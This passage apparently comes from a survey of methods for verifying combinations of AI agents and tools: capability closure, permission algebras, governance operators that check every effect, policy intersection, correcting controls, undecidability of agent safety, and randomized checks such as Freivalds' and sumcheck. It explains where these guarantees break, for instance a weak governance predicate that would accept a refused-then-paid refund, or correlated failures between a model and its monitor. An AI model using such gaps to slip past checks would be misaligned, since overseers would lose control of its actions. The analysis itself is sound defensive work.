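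Two of the paper's other theorems are also wrong as stated, though the main theorem and the closure algorithm don't depend on them. One is that adding capabilities has diminishing returns. But in the three-node example, u2 adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that contains u1. The other is that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a set is unsafe but would become safe if it lost any one member. But the closure algorithm can decide this quickly, with one run on the whole set and one run for each member left out.

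Spera then counted how often such joint dependencies occur in 900 public records of tool-use tasks from two collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6 per cent of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. For the ToolBench records, an automated rule identified these steps, and two people who checked a tenth of the sample mostly agreed with each other. Checks on two further collections were still pending.

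In the cases with joint dependencies, an ordinary workflow planner started a step before all its preconditions were present 38.2 per cent of the time when the branches finished at different moments. The paper's error margin for this figure, however, fits the full set of 383 cases better than that subset. A planner based on the closure could not make this mistake, since by definition it waits for all the preconditions, and it made none. Spera presents the zero as a proved result and the experiment as a check on the program. The ordinary planner's errors were in the order of steps, such as booking before the visa check had come back, and don't show that any pair of agents did something forbidden.

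All of this assumes that somebody has listed the rules correctly. If nobody wrote down that combining access to customers' addresses with an email tool could leak data, the calculation will classify the pair as safe. This is a serious limitation for language models, because they can copy text from one tool into another and so connect the two in ways no one planned.

### Flaws in the arrangement

Some combinations fail because of how their parts are arranged, even though no agent gains a forbidden capability. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia moderation. One component blocks a disruptive user from writing on any page, and another lets blocked users appeal by writing on a page. Each component works as intended, but together they prevent blocked users from appealing.

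Flandre and colleagues wrote twelve structural rules to catch such flaws before anyone runs the system. One rule is that two agents that negotiate need a mediator or a way to reach a decision. The researchers introduced flaws into three correct workflows to make 48 faulty ones, then disguised these in 168 variants, for instance by splitting one agent's task between two. They report that their program detected the violations reliably. Since the same people wrote the rules and planted the flaws, we can't tell from this result how many flaws in real workflows the rules would miss. Flandre and colleagues also compared ten commercial and open platforms for building agents, and found that none checked connections, expected behaviour and coordination before deployment.

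They also cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who analysed 1,642 records of agents at work and attributed 32.3 per cent of the problems to poor alignment between agents and 44.2 per cent to the design of the system, such as ambiguous roles. Tests of one agent at a time would probably have missed many of these problems. But Flandre and colleagues don't report whether the agents had passed any tests alone, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often agents that work well alone fail together.

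### Replacing one part

Companies often change one component of a working system and must then decide which of the old combinations to retest. For ordinary software, programs can find which files a change affects and rerun only the tests that depend on those files. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to retrained neural networks and found it useless. Every version had the same source code but a different file of trained weights, so checking the code selected no tests and checking the weights file selected all of them.

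In the experiments, simulated robot arms put a peg into a hole in four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. A separate network, called a module, controlled each phase. Each phase had four alternative modules, making 16 modules in total and 4^4 = 256 possible compositions of four modules, one for each phase. For a quick test, called a probe, the researchers let one module control the robot for an entire attempt and recorded how often the task succeeded. Probing every module 100 times takes 1,600 attempts, while testing every composition 100 times would take 25,600.

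One of the reach modules succeeded in 88 per cent of its solo attempts, and no other module exceeded 32 per cent. Swapping it into a composition raised the success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and swapping it out lowered the rate by 31 to 59. Across all swaps of reach modules, these effects averaged almost zero, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that updates make no difference. Qin and colleagues also blended the strong module's weights with those of the three weaker ones in small steps. Over 33 blends, the solo score and the composition's success rate had a correlation of 0.94.

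Next they used the probe to decide whether to accept each of 48 updates. They accepted a new module if its solo score was no more than five points below the old one's. An update counted as good only if it raised the composition's measured success rate, which half of them did. The probe made the right decision in 36 cases (75 per cent). Full re-evaluation, which ran the updated composition 100 times with the same five-point tolerance, was also right in 36 cases.

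Full re-evaluation got a quarter of the decisions wrong, even though the right answers came from the same 100 attempts. All twelve errors were updates with a small loss or, in one case, a tie, which the decision rule allowed but the definition of a good update did not. In an earlier version of the experiment with only 30 attempts, the measurements were too coarse to register many small losses, and full re-evaluation beat the probe by 87.5 per cent to 64.6. The later tie between the two methods therefore depends partly on how small losses are treated. As a check, Qin and colleagues took the decisions from one half of the attempts and the right answers from the other, then swapped the halves. Full re-evaluation was ahead by one update in one arrangement and behind by three in the other, so the probe does seem to be about as good on this task.

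Neither method catches harmful updates well. The probe accepted 11 of the 24 harmful updates, and full re-evaluation accepted 12. A combined method, which used the probe when the two solo scores were at least ten points apart and re-evaluated the whole composition otherwise, did somewhat better. It made 39 correct decisions with half as much testing as full re-evaluation, though its lead of three could be chance. It still accepted 9 of the harmful updates, which may be tolerable for a robot in a simulator but hardly for an agent that makes payments.

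In some cases, the probe also cannot show which modules will improve a composition. On a door-opening task, one place module succeeded in 80 per cent of its solo attempts but did not improve a composition that always failed at the grasp, because the robot never got as far as placing anything. A good grasp module raised the same composition's success rate from 0 to 83 per cent. On an easier task every module scored 100 per cent, and on four others every module scored 0, so the probe could not tell the modules apart.

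A more basic limitation is that the solo score measures whether one module can do the entire job. The four modules from the best training run had solo scores of 88, 1, 5 and 22 per cent. Multiplying these scores gives a success rate of 0.01 per cent, but the composition succeeded 71 per cent of the time. In most AI systems, no component can do the entire job. For example, a payment service cannot answer a complaint about a coat by itself. Such components need a different test, and it is an open question whether that test would predict the success of a combination as well.

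### Which assumptions would be enough?

The easiest case is a chain in which the whole fails only if some part fails. If each of five components fails in at most 3 uses out of 10,000, the chain fails in at most 15 out of 10,000. This holds even if the failures aren't independent, because adding the rates already allows for the worst case. But it requires that no failure comes from the connection itself, as with the appeals on Wikipedia. As with any test result, each part must also receive the same kind of input in the chain as in its tests.

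Independence matters when one component is meant to catch another's errors, as when a monitor checks a model's requests. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program failed together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, and there is little reason to expect failures to be more independent in two language models with similar training data. Wan and Wang's results are also evidence against independence, because failures under combined changes clustered on particular questions. For the Qwen models, about five times as many questions failed repeatedly as would be expected if all questions were equally likely to fail.

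The claim that failures involve only a limited number of interacting factors is most credible for the agent framework, which is ordinary code of the kind that NIST studied. Testers can cover its settings four or five at a time, and the work is usually manageable. Nobody has comparable evidence on how many connected tools or agents a failure in the model's own behaviour may involve.

We can infer the most about untried combinations from tests of the parts when we know the rules for how the parts combine. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, because a capability can only add to what the others can reach. So if one calculation shows that all 50 tools are safe together, all 10^15 possible sets of them are safe too. This works only for components that add abilities. An approval step takes an ability away, so removing it can make a safe system unsafe, and the model can't represent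 that.

Developers can also avoid guessing at the list of rules by programming the agent framework to refuse any transfer between tools that is not on the list. The list is then complete for every transfer that passes through the framework. It remains incomplete for transfers that bypass the framework, such as when one agent writes to a shared document and another agent later reads it.

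## When does an algebraic proof cover every combination?

Two agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, as Spera's three-node example showed. A proof can still cover every combination if designers limit how components combine. They fix a list of basic components and a list of *operators*, the permitted ways of joining parts, such as running one after another. They then prove that each basic component has the property they want and that each operator preserves it, meaning that the result has the property whenever all the joined parts do.

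An algebraic proof covers every combination by induction. In a system of 300 components that nobody has built, the last operator joins two smaller systems, so the whole system has the property if both smaller ones do. The same argument applies to each smaller system, down to the basic components, for which there is already a proof. With five basic components and three operators, the designers need eight proofs. These cover all of the roughly 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps, and everything longer. If the designers add a sixth component, they need one more proof and can keep the other eight.

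### Permission sets

An external effect is anything a component does outside its own calculations, such as reading a database or sending an email. Suppose each kind of effect requires a permission. In the shop, a step that looks up an order needs {database}, a step that gets a draft reply from the language model needs {model}, and a step that sends the reply needs {email}. A step that adds up prices needs no permissions, so its set is empty.

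Suppose the operators are sequence, branch and loop. The proof must show that the effects of any combination stay within the union of its parts' permission sets, meaning all permissions that appear in at least one of them. Let two parts have permission sets P and Q. In a sequence, each effect happens during the first part, and so is in P, or during the second, and so is in Q. A branch runs only one of its two parts, so its effects are also in P or Q. A loop repeats one part, and since P ∪ P = P, it needs the same permissions however many times it runs.

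Any arrangement of the shop's three steps uses only permissions in the set {database, model, email}. Issuing a refund requires a payment permission, which is not in the set, so no arrangement of these steps can issue one.

The argument for sequences requires the second part to stay within Q whatever the first part passes to it, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the first part is a language model, it can pass any text. A second part that can only send emails meets the condition for every text, so the proof needs no assumption about the model, but one that runs the text as a program meets it only if Q includes everything such a program might do.

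Some properties of permissions hold for each step but not for the steps combined. "Never uses both the customer database and email" is true of the lookup step and of the sending step, but false of the two in sequence. The induction fails at the sequence operator, which shows the designers where the problem is. They can forbid that particular sequence or settle for a weaker property. The union law is itself a weak property. It guarantees that the combination uses only the database and email, but it would still allow an email containing another customer's address.

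*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) proves the union law in Rocq for sequences, branches and pairs of independent programs. The basic components are pure calculation, which needs no permission, and language model calls, memory operations and calls to other programs, which each need one. The law implies that adding pure calculation to a program never adds a permission, and that joining two programs that need the same permissions gives a program that needs no others.

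An agent may also run indefinitely, but ordinary induction works down to the smallest parts and handles only things of finite size. For endless runs, McCann uses a related technique called coinduction, which involves showing that the next step is allowed and that the rest of the run satisfies the same claim. Any violation would have to happen at a particular step, and the argument rules out every step.

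### Parts that rely on each other

The union law requires nothing of a component's surroundings, but most components work only if others behave as required. The general way to handle this is an *assume-guarantee contract*, which pairs an assumption about everything around the component with a guarantee that the component meets as long as the assumption holds.

Connecting two components requires a proof that the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption. In the earlier example of the refund that came out a hundred times too large, the payment software guarantees an amount in cents and the bank assumes an amount in euros, so the proof fails and reveals the mistake before any money moves. If the proof succeeds, the pair has its own contract, made up of the first component's assumption and the second one's guarantee, and can be connected to further components in the same way.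 A new version of a component can safely replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, and every other proof remains valid.

Contracts need more care when they rely on each other. Suppose one agent sends valid orders as long as it receives valid prices, and another sends valid prices as long as it receives valid orders. Both contracts are true even if the agents exchange invalid messages from the start, because neither assumption ever holds. The reasoning becomes sound if the first messages are valid without any assumption and each later message depends only on earlier ones. Every message is then valid by induction, since each is valid if all earlier ones were. This induction doesn't work if the agents depend on each other at the same instant, because there is no first message to start from.

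Shanghooshabad (2026), in *FAOPs*, applies something close to this to the multi-step workflows that agents carry out. Every workflow declares which data fields it reads and which it returns, so the first list acts as an assumption and the second as a guarantee. A program goes through the steps and tracks which fields are certain to exist at each point. Each step adds its outputs to the list. After a branch, only fields that both arms produce remain certain. A loop adds the outputs of its body, because the body always runs at least once. If a workflow computes a balance before any step has fetched the transactions, the program rejects it. Shanghooshabad proves by induction over the operators that an accepted workflow never reads a missing field and always returns the fields it declared.

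When one workflow calls another, the checking program uses the called workflow's declared outputs and doesn't examine its steps. It therefore checks each workflow only once, however many others use it. But it also assumes that the declarations of individual steps are correct, so the software that runs the workflow has to confirm that each step delivers its declared fields. Even then, a field called "balance" can contain the wrong balance. For a language model, a contract of this kind can guarantee the format of the answer but rarely more.

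### A check before every effect

McCann mainly considers a stronger arrangement, in which no program touches the outside world directly. A program can only issue 14 kinds of request, such as a web request or a file operation, and code called a handler carries them out. A governance operator sits between the program and the handler. It turns each request into a series of checks, followed by the effect if the checks succeed.

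Any operator has to satisfy three axioms:

- Safety: whatever the program and the handler, the governed run meets a safety predicate.
- Transparency: if all the checks approve, the governed program behaves exactly as it would without governance.
- Properness: replacing a handler with an equivalent one gives an equivalent governed handler.

The axioms are independent. An operator that blocked everything would be safe but not transparent, and one that ran no checks would be the reverse. McCann derives the later results from the axioms alone, so those results apply to any system that satisfies the axioms.

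The safety predicate uses a flag that records whether permission is in force, and the flag starts at "no". Returning a result is always safe, and an internal calculation is safe if whatever follows it is safe. A check sets the flag to the answer it receives, and the run must be safe for either answer. An external effect is safe only while the flag is "yes". The flag then resets to "no", so the next effect needs a new check.

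*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) gives that definition in its text, but the Rocq code it prints for the same predicate is weaker. In the code, a check sets the flag to "yes" whatever its result, and the flag stays at "yes" after an effect. A system that asked whether it could pay a refund, was refused and paid anyway would satisfy this version. So would a system that ran one check in the morning and then made payments all day. The main theorem is compatible only with the weaker version, because the theorem covers every handler, including those that perform several effects for a single request. Under the stricter definition, the second of those effects would be unsafe.

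McCann's own operator does more than the predicate requires. It runs four checks on each request and, if any fails, loops forever without performing the effect. A separate theorem about the interpreter confirms that a denied request leads to no external effect. The shop would therefore be protected against unapproved refunds if it used this operator. But a company that built its own operator and proved only the three axioms, with the predicate as printed in the code, would not have this protection.

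Sequences and independent pairs of programs are governed whenever they run under such an operator. These composition theorems need little further argument because the safety theorem already applies to every program, including one made by combining others. McCann also shows that governing a sequence as a whole amounts to governing its first part and then its second. For permissions, composition does require the induction described above. A combined theorem then shows both that the program stays within its permission set and that its effects go through the checks. However, the programs in a pair run one after the other, so the theorems do not cover agents that act at the same time.

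McCann presents a capstone theorem that the programs one can express are exactly the programs that are governed. The theorem adds less than it seems to, because one direction repeats the safety theorem and the other follows from how the paper constructs governed programs.

McCann counts 454 theorems in the development's roughly 12,000 lines, and none of the theorems depends on a statement that Rocq accepted without proof. The breakdown in McCann's companion paper adds up to 548, so the exact number is unclear. The number of theorems is also a poor measure of strength, since 56 of the proofs only confirm that every kind of request and permission has a case, and McCann counts just 30 as core results.

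To connect the proofs with the product, McCann ran more than 70,000 random tests, 10,000 for each of seven properties. The tests compared the decisions of the code that Rocq generated from the specification, the product's interpreter, and a short reference version of the specification. At the 188th input, an early run exposed a fault in the permission logic that ordinary unit tests had missed. After the fix, the three programs never disagreed. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 inputs without a disagreement put the rate of disagreement on each property below about 0.03 per cent, for inputs like those the test generator produces. So the theorem covers every program, but the evidence that it applies to the product is partly statistical.

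The theorem guarantees that a check comes before every external effect, but not that the check decides well. All three axioms would still hold if every check approved every request. The shop could prove that its software always consults the refund rule before paying, even if somebody had typed 1,000 euros into the rule instead of 100. McCann acknowledges that the design can ensure for all programs that effects pass through a check, but not that an output is correct or a policy appropriate.

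McCann works for Mashin, Inc., which makes the system. This is a minor concern for the proofs, because McCann has published the Rocq files and anyone can rerun the checker. It matters more for the description of what the proofs achieve, because Rocq checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. A person has to notice when a definition is weaker than the surrounding text suggests, as with the flag.

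### Authority that can only shrink

Permission sets grow as programs combine, because they describe what a program needs. What a program is allowed to do should behave the opposite way. If the company, the support team and the user each set limits, the combination should respect all of them. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define an operation with this effect. A policy has seven parts, and each has its own rule for combining. Four of them are enough to show how it works:

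| Part of the policy | Company | Support team | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | orders, refunds, email | orders, refunds, search | orders, refunds |
| Budget per conversation | 5 euros | 2 euros | 2 euros |
| Needs human approval | no | yes | yes |
| Records to keep | payments | messages | payments, messages |

Two policies are combined by intersecting their tool sets, taking the smaller of their budgets and taking the union of their obligations. This operation is commutative, associative and idempotent, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the policies, how they are grouped or whether one appears twice. Tripathi and colleagues check these laws separately for each part of a policy. Each check takes one line because the laws are already known to hold for intersections, minimums and unions.

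Two theorems follow. The combined policy is at least as strict as each of the originals, so adding a policy can never widen anyone's authority. It is also the least strict policy with that property, so it forbids only what at least one of the originals forbids. The first theorem extends to delegation. When one agent hands a task to another, the second receives at most the tools of the first. By induction this holds for a chain of any length, so an agent can't gain access to a tool by asking a more powerful agent to use it.

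Budgets are harder to handle than tools because agents use them up. Suppose an agent with 10 euros left calls three others at once and gives each a limit of 10 euros. Each limit follows the delegation rule because it doesn't exceed the caller's, but together the three agents can spend 30 euros. Besides taking the minimum, the software has to subtract each share from the caller's budget when it hands it over.

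Before running a workflow, an agent framework can compute the union of the permissions the workflow's parts need and the intersection of the tools the policies allow. It can then refuse the workflow unless the union lies inside the intersection. Both calculations take a fraction of a second. A workflow that passes can still do harm by combining permitted tools, as in Spera's case.

The policy algebra also depends on correct facts. If somebody has labelled a confidential document as public, the rules can be applied correctly and still permit an email that nobody should send. According to an inequality from Tripathi and colleagues, the probability of an unsafe action getting through is at most the probability that the facts are wrong plus the probability of a mistaken decision when they are right. The algebra reduces only the second term. In their evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8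 per cent of the events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. A rule that excludes every violation should have caught all of them. They suggest that wrong facts may explain the remaining failures, though a fault in the implementation could also explain them.

### Controls that change the action

The laws so far assume that controls only judge actions, but many real controls also correct them, for example by replacing an outdated price or reducing an oversized order. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) examines how such corrections affect composition, using an agent that reorders stock. One control checks the agent's authority, the second its budget, and the third whether the data behind the order are valid. Each gives one of five responses, ranging from admitting the action to blocking it, and the strictest response applies.

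As long as no control changes anything, the order in which controls run doesn't matter, running one twice makes no difference, and adding one never makes the result more permissive. These properties follow from the laws of taking a maximum, much as the policy algebra's laws follow from those of intersection. Besanson confirmed them for the actual code with 17,151 checks, which covered every series of up to four responses. Four is enough because associativity involves only three responses at a time and the other laws involve no more.

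Even when every control works as designed, an order can exceed the agent's spending limit if the data control replaces a wrong price. In one simulated case, an order was worth 31.06 at the wrong price and 40.02 at the right one, and the agent had authority to spend up to 35.54. When all the controls judged the original order once, the authority control approved it at the wrong price. The data control then corrected the price, and the order that went out was over the limit. This happened 239 times in a run of 10,164 decisions. Besanson had deliberately set the limit between the two values in these cases, so the run shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

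When two controls both make changes, the result can also depend on which one runs first. Besanson's second control reduces the quantity until the order fits the budget. Suppose the agent tries to order 10 units at a listed price of 4 euros, the correct price is 8 euros, and the budget is 60 euros. If the price correction runs first, the order comes to 80 euros, and the budget control cuts it to 7 units. If the budget control runs first, the order comes to only 40 euros, so the quantity stays at 10. The correction then doubles the price, and the total rises to 80 euros, which is over budget. Besanson tried both sequences on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets, and the results differed for 86 of them. They also differed for 150 of 200 further combinations outside the grid.

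Besanson's repair has two phases. In the first, the controls make their changes in a fixed order, and the software recalculates everything that depends on those changes. In the second, all the controls check the final action, and the strictest response applies. Nothing changes the action during this phase, so the laws for controls that only check actions hold again. In 30 simulated runs, no action that violated a control went through.

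The guarantee depends on seven assumptions. The controls must always give the same result for the same facts. The changes must eventually stop, applying the data correction twice must have the same effect as applying it once, and the replacement data must pass the data control. The software must recalculate every value that a change affects, and every control must check the final version. Finally, everything relevant must stay the same between that check and the action. This assumption fails, for example, when two agents share a budget of 100 euros and both pass the final check for an 80-euro payment before either has paid.

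These assumptions are realistic for two simple corrections. With three or more, one correction may make another necessary again, and Besanson leaves open when the process ends and whether it always gives the same result. Either way, the order of the corrections is part of the policy, so somebody has to choose it and write it down.

Besanson found another problem that appears only over many actions. The data control takes its replacement prices from a store of values it accepted earlier, so a wrong but plausible price can pass all the controls, enter the store and later replace a correct one. In the simulated daily workflow, this caused an average of 14.7 bad replacements per run. Requiring three consistent observations before a value entered the store reduced the average to 0.2. A proof about single actions would not have revealed the problem, because each action had passed every control.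 An induction over the whole series would have to include the claim that the store contains only correct prices, and a control that misses plausible errors can't keep that claim true.

### The limit for unrestricted agents

All these proofs restrict either what the components can do or how they combine. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) drop these restrictions. They model an agent as a fixed language model that can run any program on a general-purpose computer, read the output and continue. They call an agent unsafe if it ever runs a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. They prove that agent safety is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether any given agent is safe. They show that such an algorithm could also be used to determine whether any given program will ever stop,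 which is the best-known undecidable problem.

The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper claims more than their theorem proves. The theorem rules out a method that works for all agents, but any particular agent may still have a proof of safety. A verification method can be sound, but they prove that every sound method is incomplete, meaning that it fails to certify some safe agent.

Real agents are also finite. They have a limited context (the text and results they can take into account), store numbers of limited size, and use tools with time limits. Franco and Gershenson show that with all three limits the question becomes decidable, provided an algorithm can recognise a dangerous request. The agent then has a finite number of possible contexts, so one can simulate it until it stops or repeats a context. Removing any one of the limits makes the question undecidable again. Requiring an algorithm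 that recognises dangerous requests is also demanding, since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like the dangerous one.

The simulation can take far too long to be useful. For a context of L entries with values up to B, the upper limit on the number of rounds is (B + 3)^L, which is about 10^60 for only 10 entries with values up to a million. A cleverer method probably would not help in general, because the bounded problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in this class is complete if one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for checking bounded agents would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe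 that no such method exists. This holds even for someone who has the agent's full description, but it applies to the worst case, and many individual agents may be easy to check.

The permission law avoids these results because it covers only which permissions a workflow's steps have. Reading the list of steps is enough to tell whether any step has permission to issue refunds, while whether the workflow will ever issue one can depend on everything it calculates along the way. McCann's theorem avoids them because the governance operator puts a check before each effect in every program. By Rice's theorem, every property of what programs compute is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do, and here all governed programs have it. The programs inside the operator can still be as complicated as any others, and nobody can predict in general which requests they will make.

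Algebraic proofs can lead to false alarms. If a workflow contains a refund step in a branch that never runs, the union law still includes the payment permission, so a strict policy rejects a harmless workflow. The proofs are also limited to properties that one can read from the structure or enforce at the boundary, such as which tools an agent uses, and people usually mean more than that by safety. They hold only if every effect goes through the framework.

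The largest drawback is that the agent can do less. If one of its tools runs arbitrary code with full access to the computer, the permission set contains "run code", and the union law remains true but is almost uninformative. To get a useful guarantee, the designers have to replace that tool with narrower ones, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund of up to 100 euros, or confine the code so that its own effects need permissions too. The agent can then do only what somebody provided for. This matters little for a shop assistant, but it may remove most of the value of an agent whose main use is to write and run its own programs.

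## When can a few tests settle every case?

Algebraic laws can replace tests, as they do for permissions, or make them far more informative. A tester who knows enough about the structure of a program or formula can use a few tests to prove that it is right for every input, or to reduce the chance of missing an error to one in a million or less.

### Tests that amount to a proof

A polynomial is an expression built from additions and multiplications, such as 3x² + 2x − 5, and its degree is the highest power in it, here 2. Any d + 1 points on the graph of a polynomial of degree at most d determine the polynomial, because a polynomial of degree at most d is zero for at most d values of x unless it is zero everywhere. If two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points, their difference is zero at all of those points, so it is zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same.

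Take the claim that, for every whole number n,

1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)².

Five tests are enough to prove that 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = n²(n + 1)²/4 for every whole number n ≥ 0. The right side is a polynomial of degree 4 in n. So is the left, because the sum of the first n cubes is always a polynomial of degree 4. Two such polynomials are identical if they agree at five points, and both sides equal 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four tests would not be enough, because adding n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the right side changes nothing for n = 0 to 3 but gives 124 instead of 100 for n = 4.

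The tester has to learn the polynomial's degree from something other than the tests. Suppose a courier's program calculates postage from a parcel's weight with a formula of degree 2, so that three parcels of different weights are enough to check it. If a programmer has added a surcharge above 30 kilos, the program no longer computes a polynomial, and it can still pass if all three parcels weigh less than that. Somebody has to read the code to rule this out.

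A sorting network is a fixed series of comparators, each of which takes the values on two wires chosen in advance and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. With 16 inputs there are 16!, or about 2 × 10^13, possible orderings, and testing them all at a million a second would take 242 days. According to the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every input. It is therefore enough to test the 2^16 = 65,536 such sequences, which takes less than a tenth of a second at the same rate.

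An example with four inputs shows why this works. Suppose a network receives 7, 3, 9, 5 and returns 3, 7, 5, 9, which is wrong because 7 comes before 5. If we replace every number above 5 with 1 and the others with 0, the input becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two values, so the comparators move the zeros and ones just as they moved the original numbers. Where two values have become equal, it makes no difference whether a comparator swaps them. The network therefore returns 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also wrong. Any other failure leads to a failure on zeros and ones in the same way, so a 16-input network that passes all 65,536 tests sorts every input correctly.

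This argument works only because a sorting network does nothing except compare and swap. An ordinary sorting program could contain a line that treats the number 42 differently, and no test with zeros and ones would trigger it. The number of tests still grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 64 inputs needs 2^64 tests, as many as the XOR identity requires for 32-bit numbers.

### Letting the checker toss coins

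Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a product that someone else has calculated.

Given n × n matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker makes a list r of n zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. The checker then calculates Br, multiplies it by A, and compares the result with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes about 3n². If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, they differ with probability at least one half.

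Suppose the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. The comparison reveals the error if the second entry of r is 1 and misses it if that entry is 0, because the checker multiplies the error by that entry. When C contains several errors, they can cancel each other out. But changing the entry of r that multiplies any one of them from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, whatever the other coins showed. At most one of that entry's two values can therefore make the results match.

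After k rounds of Freivalds' check, each with new coin flips, the probability that a wrong product has passed every round is at most 2^-k. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for computing the product itself, and miss an error at most once in a million times. The check can also serve as a test oracle. If a language model writes a fast program for multiplying matrices, the check can test each result, so no one has to trust the program.

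Random choices help even more with polynomials in several variables. Suppose two formulas have 20 variables, each with powers up to 3. Proving that they are equal with a fixed set of points would take 4^20 tests, about a trillion. The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* makes it possible to use just one or two. Let P be a polynomial of total degree d that is not zero everywhere, where the total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. Let S be a finite set of |S| numbers. If the checker picks the value of each variable independently and at random from S, then

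Pr[P = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether two such formulas are equal *polynomial identity testing*. The checker applies the lemma to the difference between the formulas, which here has a total degree of at most 20 × 3 = 60. If S contains 60 billion numbers, the probability that a test at one random point will miss a false identity is at most one in a billion. With two points, it is at most one in a billion billion. Without any known structure, one passed test would be almost worthless, because the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the failure rate.

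A checker of this kind is not strictly sound, because it can accept a false claim. But the person running it can make the probability of that as small as they like. The limit holds for every false claim, including one an adversary designed to pass, because the randomness comes from the checker's own coin flips. In ordinary random testing, the randomness comes from sampling typical use, and an attacker can send atypical inputs.

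However, the adversary has to commit to an answer before the checker tosses the coins. An adversary who knew that the second entry of r would be 0 could put anything in the second column of C without being detected.

### Testing for the structure itself

Testers who don't know whether a program has the required structure can test for that too, although they then learn less. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised the classic method, *linearity testing*. Consider a function f that takes 64 binary digits and returns one. It is linear if, for all x and y,

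f(x XOR y) = f(x) XOR f(y).

In each round, the tester picks x and y at random and checks this equation. If a function differs from every linear function on a share δ of its inputs, it fails each round with probability at least δ. After 3,000 rounds without a failure, the calculation used for failure rates gives a 95 per cent upper limit on δ of about 0.1 per cent.

The tester can conclude only that f is close to some linear function. The two may still differ on 0.1 per cent of inputs, or about 18 million billion, and a function with a single wrong value would almost certainly pass. The test also does not show that f is close to the right linear function, since a program that always returns 0 passes every round.

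Some of this uncertainty can be removed by calculating f(x XOR r) XOR f(r) for a random r instead of using f(x) directly. Both r and x XOR r are random inputs, so f has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of deviating at each. The result therefore agrees with the nearby linear function at least 99.8 per cent of the time, even if f deviates at x itself. Repeating this with different random values of r and taking the majority result makes the answer more reliable.

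### Proving that a model produced a reply

A customer who uses a language model over the internet receives only text and can't tell whether the provider has switched to a cheaper model. A *cryptographic proof of inference* shows that a particular model produced a particular reply, and the customer can check the proof without having the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system for models whose weights are public.

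Floating-point results can vary with the order of the additions, so the original model has no single exact result for a provider to prove. Solberg therefore converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. A program translates each step of that version into polynomial equations, with lookup tables for steps such as rounding. The equations use arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2 billion, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, for example, a provider could cheat by claiming that 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves the remainder 1. To prevent this, Solberg proves that both sides of every equation stay below p.

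The provider runs the model, records all the intermediate values and publishes a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that makes it infeasible to change the record afterwards. For a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model with 32 billion parameters, the record contains about 117 billion numbers, including the weights. A random sample of these would probably miss a single wrong number.

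Proof systems avoid this by turning the record into a polynomial. For any table of 2^n numbers, there is exactly one polynomial in n variables, with no variable raised to a power above 1, that equals the table's entries when every variable is 0 or 1. Changing one entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the polynomials for two different tables with 2^37 entries (137 billion) agree at a random point with probability at most 37/|S|, where S is the set from which each coordinate is drawn. Solberg uses a number system with about 2^124 elements, so the probability is below 10^-35.

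To check that the equations hold throughout the table, the verifier uses the *sumcheck protocol*. Suppose the provider claims a total for a polynomial summed over all 2^n combinations of zeros and ones:

1. The provider sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which should be the sum over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number r.
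3. The provider must now show that the sum with the first variable set to r equals g(r), and the two repeat the steps for the next variable.

If the total is false, g must be false too to pass the second step. A false g is very unlikely to agree with the true one at a random r, so the provider almost always has another false claim to defend. After n rounds (30 for a sum of a billion terms), every variable has a random value and the verifier needs to evaluate the original polynomial at only one point.

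In practice, the provider usually calculates the random numbers from the commitments with a cryptographic hash function, so that nobody has to exchange messages. A dishonest provider can then keep trying until it gets favourable numbers. In Solberg's system, the error limit is 2^-103 per round, which makes this hopeless.

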